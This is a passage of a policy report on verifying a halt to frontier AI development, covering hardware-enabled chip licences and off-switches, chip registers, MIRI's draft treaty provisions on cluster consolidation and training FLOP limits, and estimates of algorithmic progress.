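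Licences that expire would let a regulator limit a chip's work as well as measure it. Each licence permits one identified chip to do a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. The regulator would know the most that each chip could have done since its last renewal. At top speed an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 117,000 licences that each cover a day's work. Someone could carry the licences into a data center that has no internet connection. Aguirre also imagines licences for a particular model, so that a governor could turn the model off by withholding the next licence.

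Aguirre says less about speed limits, which would cap the rate of a model's inference. A single chip runs far below his cap, so the limit has to apply to a group of chips. He suggests enforcing it by restricting which chips can connect, or by "more sophisticated means" that he does not describe. If the limit worked, it would assure the governor that no system on those chips ran faster than the law allowed.

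An allow-list names the other chips with which a chip may exchange data. Training a large model currently takes very fast connections among thousands of chips, so the list limits the size of a training cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe one version with a fixed group of chips and another with a maximum number of chips that a regulator can change. A fixed group is awkward because chips in large clusters fail and need replacing. Encrypted connections could enforce either version, since a chip without the right key could not read the traffic. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its link to the host computer, but its faster direct links to other chips would probably need their own. The regulator would have proof of a cluster's maximum size without seeing any code.

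Attested training would come closest to proving compliance with the cap. The hardware would sign a record of the code, data and amount of computation that produced a model, and the developer could show it to an auditor or a foreign government. In one design, a secure processor beside each chip attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, and the receipts add up to the total computation behind the finished model. That is nearly the backward count that Aguirre's accounting requires. But the record describes only the model that the developer chose to present, so it cannot show that the company did not train another one elsewhere.

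Unlike phone locks, which protect owners from thieves, these controls would have to withstand tampering by the chips' owner, who might have a state's resources and strong reasons to disable them.

### How ready the hardware is

Aguirre believes that today's AI chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of these controls. He points to phones that their makers can lock remotely and to processors on which IBM and Intel unlock extra capacity for paying customers. These are precedents for individual parts but do not amount to a working system for AI clusters, which fits the low readiness grades that Barnett and colleagues gave such controls.

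The most developed plan for such a system comes from a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The series overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. The processor would then issue a certificate without revealing the developer's data. Anyone could inspect the processor's design, and changing the rules would require the consent of parties named in advance, so it would suit a treaty better than a lock controlled by the seller.

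Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to add such functions.

| Method | Works on chips already sold? | Speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Yes | Fast | Can show what ran but cannot block a forbidden run |
| Firmware, the low-level code in the device | Yes, with the manufacturer's help | Fast | Relies on whatever security the chip already has |
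| A device added to the server | Yes | Intermediate | Someone has to install it in each machine |
| New circuits in the chip or its board | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter at the frontier | Needs the chip designer's cooperation |

For the last estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, and they expect older chips to remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as their target for large-scale deployment because companies are building so many data centers this decade. Only the other three methods could come near that date.

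Informal estimates based on conversations with chip companies are similar for changes to the chip itself, at more than two years, but much shorter for other changes. Manufacturers could add a small controller to a server board within a few months, and a firmware change takes one or two months. Nvidia expects to release Feynman, the generation after its current Rubin chips, in 2028, so a function that wasn't ready for that design would have to wait for a later one.

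The existing components are modest. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which are hard to falsify and could help identify the chip's workload. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing signed records of how a model was trained. Nvidia had released an early version of the secure computing environment that such records depend on, but in April 2025 it worked only within a single server, and frontier training takes thousands of servers. Manufacturers already sell sealed enclosures for small security processors, but an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat.

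A more radical design exists only on paper. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to scatter thousands of small "security blocks" through each chip. Each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as routing data. It would work in five steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that grants permission.
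3. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the permitted amount of work to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip is switched on, so restarting it does not get around the limit. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, a flaw in the blocks could disable legal chips, and a chip's requests would send about 10 kilobytes out of data centers that may allow no outgoing data.

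Petrie chose a design in which chips need continual permission to run because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. Such a chip would stop when its permission ran out, and nobody would have to find it. No other mechanism in Aguirre's plan deals so directly with a hidden cluster. But the design needs new circuits, so it faces the same delays as any other change to the chip.

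The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends a three-year research program costing about $30 million to turn hardware-enabled verification into a mature prototype. Industry would then have to make it suitable for production. A single large data center costs far more than the program, so money is not the main obstacle. IFP argues that no company has all the skills, resources and incentives needed to do the work in time. If such a program is the right next step, governments cannot plan a halt in the next two or three years around these chips.

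### Chips already sold

AI chips sold before the new designs appear will lack the new circuits. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued through the one to four years needed to change the leading designs, the total computing power of chips without the circuits would grow to between 2 and 28 times its current level. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that methods that work on existing chips are especially valuable.

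A halt could not solve the problem by waiting for old chips to become obsolete. Old chips stop mattering at the frontier because companies buy so many better ones, and Petrie and Aarne say that replacement would take longer if purchases grew more slowly. A halt that restricted new chips or large clusters could slow that growth a great deal. The old chips would also keep working. At 50 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s need 6.4 years for 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre cites a finding from image recognition that the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, after three years the same chips could match the result of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about five months.

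Governments could instead update the old chips, but technicians would have to know where a machine was to install a device in it. Firmware can be sent over the internet, but an owner can decline the update, as Scher and colleagues warned. The update would therefore reach the owners least likely to cheat. A regulator could not tell an H100 without the update from one that had broken or been scrapped, because neither would respond to location checks or request a licence.

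Aguirre argues that the supply chain is so concentrated that verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. The argument is persuasive for new chips, and for old ones in the data centers of the biggest cloud providers. It is much weaker for chips that have passed through resellers, because Nvidia cannot update a chip for a buyer it doesn't know about. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that smugglers and intermediaries have already diverted AI chips on a large scale to countries under American export controls.

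Some owners would come forward if they gained by it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might relax export controls on chips they could monitor, and Petrie and Aarne think add-on monitoring devices would be particularly useful in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. A Chinese company might accept a monitoring device on its old chips in exchange for better ones. A secret military project would probably not accept one, although its chips matter most.

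Hardware controls work best once a government has a good register, but cannot replace one. After inspectors have found a chip, they could use a licence or an attested record to learn what it does without exposing the owner's code. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the wait for new hardware by gathering most chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could also use instruments outside the chips.

### The "Pause Button" and its chain of custody

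*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines controls built into chips with a system for tracking them from factory to user. One of its eight authors works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and most of the others are independent researchers. The paper proposes no fixed cap of its own. A panel of experts would revise the threshold, lowering it when a model reached a given level of ability with less computation than earlier models.

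Al Ramiah and colleagues include Aguirre's chip functions in their plan and estimate how soon they could be ready. They think licences enforced by firmware could be ready within a year, though with weak protection, and limits on connections between chips could also take less than a year. They expect a FLOP cap enforced by secure hardware to need several years of research. They add "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's parameters during training so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without approval. This would hinder theft and early release, but it would not stop the developer from using the model internally.

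They have little confidence in limits on connections, because researchers at DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips with about one hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. If that method scales up, Aguirre's allow-lists would limit the size of each group but wouldn't stop the groups from training one model together. Only a count that followed the model from group to group, such as the receipts described above, would show the total computation.

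Aguirre's requirements apply mainly to manufacturers and the chips themselves, and he says little about resale. The Pause Button plan would track each powerful chip from the factory onward in a central register like the one proposed in Asterisk, and would also record each chip's location and declared use. Factories would report how many chips they made, and inspectors would compare those reports with shipping and customs documents. Cloud providers would check their customers. Governments could also set production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines.

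These records would provide an independent list of the chips that should be reporting, which the chip functions lack. If the register showed 5,000 chips at a company and only 4,000 had requested licences, an inspector would know to ask the company about the other 1,000. Because registration would begin at manufacture, this comparison would miss chips sold before the register existed. For those, Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on audits of data centers, customs checks and possible surprise inspections. They also suggest restricting noncompliant operators' access to firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity, though a government could cut off the electricity only if it already knew which building the chips were in.

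## The chip register and declared facilities in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would give each country that joined 120 days to find every sizeable group of AI chips already on its territory, list the chips in a register and house them where foreign inspectors can visit. This covers chips owned by companies, universities and governments. Article II defines which chips count, Article III creates the organization that would receive the registers, Article V sets the rules for existing chips, and Article VI deals with new ones. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. They call its numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that governments would have to write.

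### The Executive Council and its technical staff

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General with a four-year term, would do the daily work, such as approving chip movements. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions. The Council could invite other countries to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but only members would decide.

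Scher and colleagues want the Council to have few members so that it can respond quickly. They allow for more members, although MIRI's later summary describes the two countries as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the only ones.

A second version of the treaty would spread power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a halt. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority.

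The difference affects the register because the minimum cluster size it covers may have to fall. In both drafts the Director-General can lower the limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either Washington or Beijing could let it lapse by withholding consent under the November draft, but neither could do so alone under the online draft. Owners of newly covered chips might also wait out the month, since neither draft sets a deadline for moving them. Both governments may refuse to join without a veto, but the vetoes make the limit hard to tighten later.

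### Which chips count

The register covers any set of AI chips with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster. To compare different chips, the draft multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers or 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. An owner therefore could not lower a cluster's measured capacity by choosing a different number format, as ControlAI's threshold might allow. Sixteen H100s score 253,440, so the register covers any set of AI chips with a higher total, even if the chips come from different makers.

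Chips belong to one cluster if any of three things is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Someone has networked them to perform a task together.

Three standard eight-chip servers in one building form a covered cluster even if no cable joins them. Apparently 1,000 boxed chips in a warehouse do too, though ControlAI's licences would not cover them. If an owner spread 48 chips evenly over four buildings, the first test would not cover them, but the second would if the links were fast, and the third would if all the chips worked on one training run. Scher and colleagues set the speed threshold at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so ordinary users would stay below it. The third test is the hardest to enforce, since an inspector who visits one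 building cannot see that its chips share a task with chips in another.

The definition covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, while Article V exempts those below 16, so a cluster of exactly 16, such as two servers with eight H100s each, falls under neither rule. The draft also counts hardware that was built for other purposes but works well for AI. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that rate, 100 gaming computers in one hall would amount to between 10 and 33 H100-equivalents, which could put them over the threshold. MIRI wants to leave ordinary users alone, so the annex that defines AI chips would have to address gaming halls.

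The limit is lower than those in the other two plans. ControlAI would require a licence at about 101 H100s, and Aguirre would require reports at about 1,000.

### A university with 40 chips

Suppose a university department keeps 40 H100s in five servers, which cost about $1.25 million at the team's 2025 price. The servers are in one room, so they form a covered cluster. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic and at 50 percent utilization, the cluster could reach the first threshold in about three days and the second in almost ten months.

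The department would report its chips to its own government, which would enter them in the national register and send the register to the Technical Body within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, the equipment that connects them, and serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The government would have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

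The department could not keep the cluster in its own building, because the team's plan moves clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of shared facilities. It also could not split the chips into three groups of 13 or 14, because Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to get below the limit. But the article names no reference date, so a department that divided its chips while governments were still negotiating might escape the prohibition.

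To move the servers, the government would give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the move and ask for records of who held the chips at each stage. If the new facility were abroad, both governments would agree on the route and the handover with the Technical Body. In an emergency the government could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. The online draft is slightly looser, because its agency must have the chance to observe a transfer but need not approve it.

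The university would still own the chips, and its researchers would use them over the internet, as cloud customers do. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, and they are probably right about most work on AI models. The arrangement would be harder on a medical school that is not allowed to send patient records off site, or on engineers who study the chips themselves. Governments could ease the move by buying the chips or subsidizing the electricity at the new site. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for fair compensation.

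If one of the 40 chips failed, it would stay on the register as a working chip until the Technical Body certified its destruction. The university could not scrap it unsupervised or sell its parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could write off good chips as broken and take them to a hidden site, or sell broken ones to someone who could repair them.

A company with 50,000 chips would face less upheaval, because data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, in private hands, if their owners could install adequate security and monitoring. The draft does not settle what would happen to sites between 1,000 and 10,000. Small owners would do most of the moving, although each poses far less danger than a large data center, because inspectors can be stationed at a few hundred sites but not at every university.

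Declared facilities would have to be open to physical inspection, which might mean being within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the Technical Body could tell it to use fewer. Governments should also try not to house AI chips with other computers, because mixing them could make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. The 1991 START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason. MIRI's team admits that separating the machines could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed data center.

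The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could locate the largest data centers in days or weeks, but that consolidation could take longer because governments might have to build more space for the chips. Under their timetable for the search, authorities would have 100 days to bring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents under monitoring, and about two years to find those between 16 and 100. The department's 40 chips fall in the second group. The university would have to report them within months, but other countries could not be confident for two years that every similar department had done so. Because even an honest government might miss the deadline, a dishonest one could blame the same difficulties for its delay.

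The team considers setting deadlines by site size instead. Countries might have 10 days to declare and consolidate sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000, with smaller sites to follow. This would match the deadlines to what inspectors can do, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

### What the register leaves out

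Chips held in groups too small to form a covered cluster would not appear in the register. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale and to notice when someone collects enough of them to form a covered cluster. The notes to Article V suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and sale but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new ones. They give no count of loose chips, so this is hard to check. Someone who bought 15 chips from each of 67 owners would have about 1,000, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A government that made only modest efforts might never connect such small purchases.

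Governments could close much of this gap by registering chips outside declared facilities without moving them. The draft registers the chips in declared facilities and no others. Registration alone would only require small owners to file a form and update it at each sale. It would also extend the system to private individuals, whom the team has tried to keep out of it.

The more serious omission is a secret state project, because each government writes its own register. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search, so they also rely on intelligence agencies and inspections. The register still helps those agencies, because once a country has declared its clusters, any other cluster they find is a violation, whatever its chips are used for. Without a register, the accuser would have to prove that the chips had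 been used for something forbidden.

### Why the limit is 16

A lower limit leaves violators with less computing power, but it also makes their clusters harder to find. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, and how hard the team thinks each is to locate.

| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
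|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to complete the smallest training run the draft bans, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". A run the size of GPT-4's, about 10²⁵ FLOP, would take 20 years. The same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in a week, so owners of small clusters could fairly easily train at that scale without the required approval, but the team thinks such training probably poses little risk. The team also wanted to avoid affecting hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips. The limit would affect universities more, since 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, as MIRI notes.

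The two-year margin depends on the ban on research into better algorithms. Without the ban, at the threefold yearly improvement the team cites, the margin would shrink to about eight months after one year and to under three months after two. The team acknowledges that the chip limit might have to fall to eight.

That lower figure, eight, is the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website also sets the limit at 16, with a note that this is twice what the book mentions as clearly safe but is likely to stay safe "for some time yet". Halving the limit would only double the length of an illegal run, from two years to four, while a violator who combined ten small clusters would cut it tenfold. Because a standard server holds eight chips, the lower limit would also require anyone with two servers to declare both, and the authorities would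 have many more sites to find. Sixteen seems a reasonable starting point if governments watch for people who combine loose chips, which is the duty that the draft states most weakly.

### New chips, from the factory to the data center

Article VI would track every new AI chip from its manufacture until its installation in a declared facility. The Technical Body would coordinate monitoring at the plants that make the main processors and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and at those that test, package and assemble the parts. The draft leaves the method to an annex, but with monitors at several stages, inspectors could compare the counts. If a chip design used eight memory stacks and a packaging plant received 80,000 stacks, inspectors would expect 10,000 finished chips, minus any failures. A plant could report working chips as defective, so the rule that defective chips count as working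 until their certified destruction is as useful in a factory as in a data center.

Plants that make AI chips also make chips for products such as smartphones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because current AI chips have large memories and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. The team compares the task with inspections under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. But a box of AI chips looks like a box of any other chips, so inspectors would have to work inside the plants, which the missile treaty did not allow.

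If the Technical Body could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the body declared that acceptable measures were in place. Either member of the Council can veto the body's decisions, so the United States could apparently keep a Chinese plant from resuming AI chip production by vetoing that declaration, and China could do the same to an American plant. Negotiators would probably want to settle this before either government signed.

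Taiwan complicates the system because TSMC is based there and China claims the island as its own territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent shows that international inspections in Taiwan are possible, though TSMC's plants are far more important to the world economy than Taiwan's reactors.

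Member countries could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the Technical Body tracking each sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent. The team proposes this stricter rule because chips usually last only a few years, while a country that joined, built its own factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years. Members could also keep making and using chips under supervision, which gives countries a reason to join.

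Articles V and VI are not quite consistent. Under Article VI, every new AI chip would end up in a declared facility, which leaves no obvious way for a small laboratory to buy four new chips and keep them. Article V is written as if such purchases will continue. If governments followed Article VI strictly, the stock of chips outside declared facilities would stop growing and would shrink as they wore out. This would do more to close the gap in monitoring than "reasonable efforts" would. Small laboratories would then depend on old chips or remote access.

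The Council could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year. This would let owners replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but would prevent a country from building up a stock that it could use after leaving the agreement. A country that seized a million H100-equivalents in declared facilities could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, or six days with two million. Registration would not lengthen these times, because declared chips work as fast as hidden ones once their owner expels the inspectors. The draft gives no figure for the limit, and both governments would have to agree on one. The online draft has no such limit.

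### Four alternatives to consolidation

Governments could track only new chips, so that they would not have to search for old ones. Supporters of this approach argue that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock. Scher and colleagues answer that unmonitored old chips would be dangerous however small their share. They think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The old chips would eventually wear out, so the gap in tracking would be largest in the first years of an agreement, when its members had the least reason to trust one another.

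The team rejects voluntary declaration, though it would be easier politically, because some owners would refuse and because China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips. The first reason is sound, since a legal duty lets police search a company that has declared nothing and lets courts punish it. The second is weaker, since a government willing to cheat could omit chips from a compulsory register just as easily. Only outside checks can reduce that suspicion. The team's plan also relies heavily on owners' voluntary cooperation. The team estimates that programs to buy chips or to house them on good terms could account for a large part of consolidation within each country.

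Remote monitoring might let the university keep its 40 chips on campus. Scher and colleagues reject it for now because owners could bypass the security of current chips. They cite a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that ideal chip security would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, Scher's team knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take two to five years, so good mechanisms would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030. The team thinks technicians could then add them to old chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

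This is a good argument for finding the chips now, but a weaker one for moving them, because inspectors could install cameras and power meters at the university. Moving the chips saves inspectors' time, which matters much more if there are thousands of small sites than if there are hundreds. The draft cites no count of clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, so governments would have to make one before they could judge whether relocation was worth the expense. They could also let universities take their chips back once remote monitoring worked. The team leaves this possibility open when it says that secure chips might not need to be in central facilities.

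Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments destroyed every AI chip and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Under the draft, the chips would survive and breakout time could be a matter of weeks. They keep the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI systems and because they think governments would more readily accept such an agreement. They are "optimistic" that strong verification, with the will to enforce the rules, would stop a violator in time.

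Consolidation makes enforcement easier. Other countries would know where the chips were and could disable them, which might deter a government from cheating. The threat is credible against a small state but much less so against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would probably host most of the chips. The draft would require a country that withdrew to give 12 months' notice and to surrender its clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but a government that had decided to race for superintelligence could ignore both requirements.

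The team mentions three ways to make withdrawal harder but put none of them in the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. They could require new chips to have locks that open only with several countries' permission. Or they could place important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if a member withdrew. This last option would need no new chip technology, but both governments would find it hard to send their computing power abroad. Any of the three would lengthen breakout time without giving up the benefits of existing AI, so the governments have options besides keeping the chips at home or destroying them.

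Governments would also have to find AI chips before they could destroy them, and any cluster they missed would have no legal rivals. Destruction would be simpler to enforce, though, because any AI chip that inspectors found afterwards would be illegal, whatever it was computing. The draft comes closest to destruction in its rule that chips whose use the Technical Body cannot verify must stay switched off, with inspectors checking that they do. That would remove the doubt about what the chips were doing, but a government that expelled the inspectors could switch them on again the same day.

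## Training limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Once governments have registered their chips, Article IV of MIRI's draft limits how much training anyone may do on them, including governments, companies and universities. Scher and colleagues set all the limits in total FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
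| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft defines training as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the limits cover pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a company could not avoid the lower limit on post-training by calling the work a continuation of pre-training.

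As with cluster size, a developer could not make a training run look smaller by choosing a different number format. The draft counts the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one full operation even though it does about half the work of a 16-bit one.

The Technical Body could authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either member of the Executive Council could veto an exception, so Washington or Beijing could block one for a hospital system in India, for example.

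### Approval for a medium-sized run

Suppose the university department with 40 H100s wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about two weeks on its chips. Its government would first have to give the Technical Body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Because the data might include medical records or trade secrets, the body's staff could examine it only under supervision, with a log of each access. If the department refused them sufficient access, the body could reject the run.

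Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to visit the facility and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body would maintain. During training, the department could make only small changes that the body had approved in advance. The body could also ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

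This is a lot of supervision for two weeks of computing. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors to answer, so a delay could stop a project as effectively as a refusal. Either country's inspectors could also withhold approval to hold back a commercial rival, and the article provides no appeal. But supervision would give the Technical Body a steady supply of recent models to test, so it could learn whether AI was improving despite the agreement.

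### How low the limits are

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind many models already in use. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its reasoning model R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

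The largest projects exceed the limit by far more. When the draft appeared, they used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit. If their compute has kept doubling every six months, the pace Aguirre describes for the past decade, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2,000 times the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They expect models below 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the methods of mid-2025, and they want a buffer in case the methods improve. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also lists the strong abilities of current models as a factor. Arms control offers precedents for limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States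 and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

MIRI's limits are also much lower than those in the other two plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which contain thresholds. It lists *A Narrow Path* as banning very large training runs and very fast systems, in addition to setting licensing thresholds.

| Plan | Bans training above | Regulates training above | Limits on speed |
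|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; ban above 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Reports above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second; ban above 10²⁰ |

MIRI would thus ban runs a thousand times smaller than the other two would. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" category at 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulates those models without banning them. MIRI's limit would prohibit some runs that European law does not yet treat as especially risky.

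### What 16 chips can do

The limits on training depend on the cap of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored chips. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic", 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, they would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

The ban on large training runs is fairly well protected, because few people would spend two years on an illegal run that a larger hidden cluster could finish in weeks. The post-training limit is much less protected, even though it applies to models that are already powerful.

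Many of the models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP are open, meaning their developers have published the parameters. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek's V3 can keep a copy indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using such models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. A violator who starts with V3 benefits from the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP already used to train it, and could use 16 chips to exceed the post-training limit in under three months.

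Reducing the chip limit to eight would only increase the time a small cluster needs to reach the post-training limit from 73 days to 146. Lowering the post-training limit would not help either, because the cluster would pass it sooner. Article II also applies the limit to each run separately, so the annexes would need a rule for adding successive runs together. Aguirre's method, which counts all the computation in a model's history, would avoid that problem. For open models, then, the draft relies less on slow hardware than on keeping people from finding better post-training methods.

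### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving in computation. At that rate, governments would have to cut the chip limit to a third each year to keep the same margin of safety. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. By MIRI's comparison of H100s with consumer PCs, it would equal a single home computer after about three and a half to four and a half years. The team doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to do so.

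The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three other estimates that imply a saving of about three- to fourfold a year, including a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two analyses from December 2025 gave higher figures.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their results on 38 tests. They then assumed this relationship:

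ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

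This estimate is fragile because k rests on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold saving each year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. The full range is from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for the models with the best algorithms at each date and got about ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability on a common index, it measures how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach that level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the analyst settled on 20-fold, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

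Results for individual ability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort the method's results. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The analyst removed both and still found 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the weighted average. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests and newer models use more computation when they answer. But he agreed that threefold was too low.

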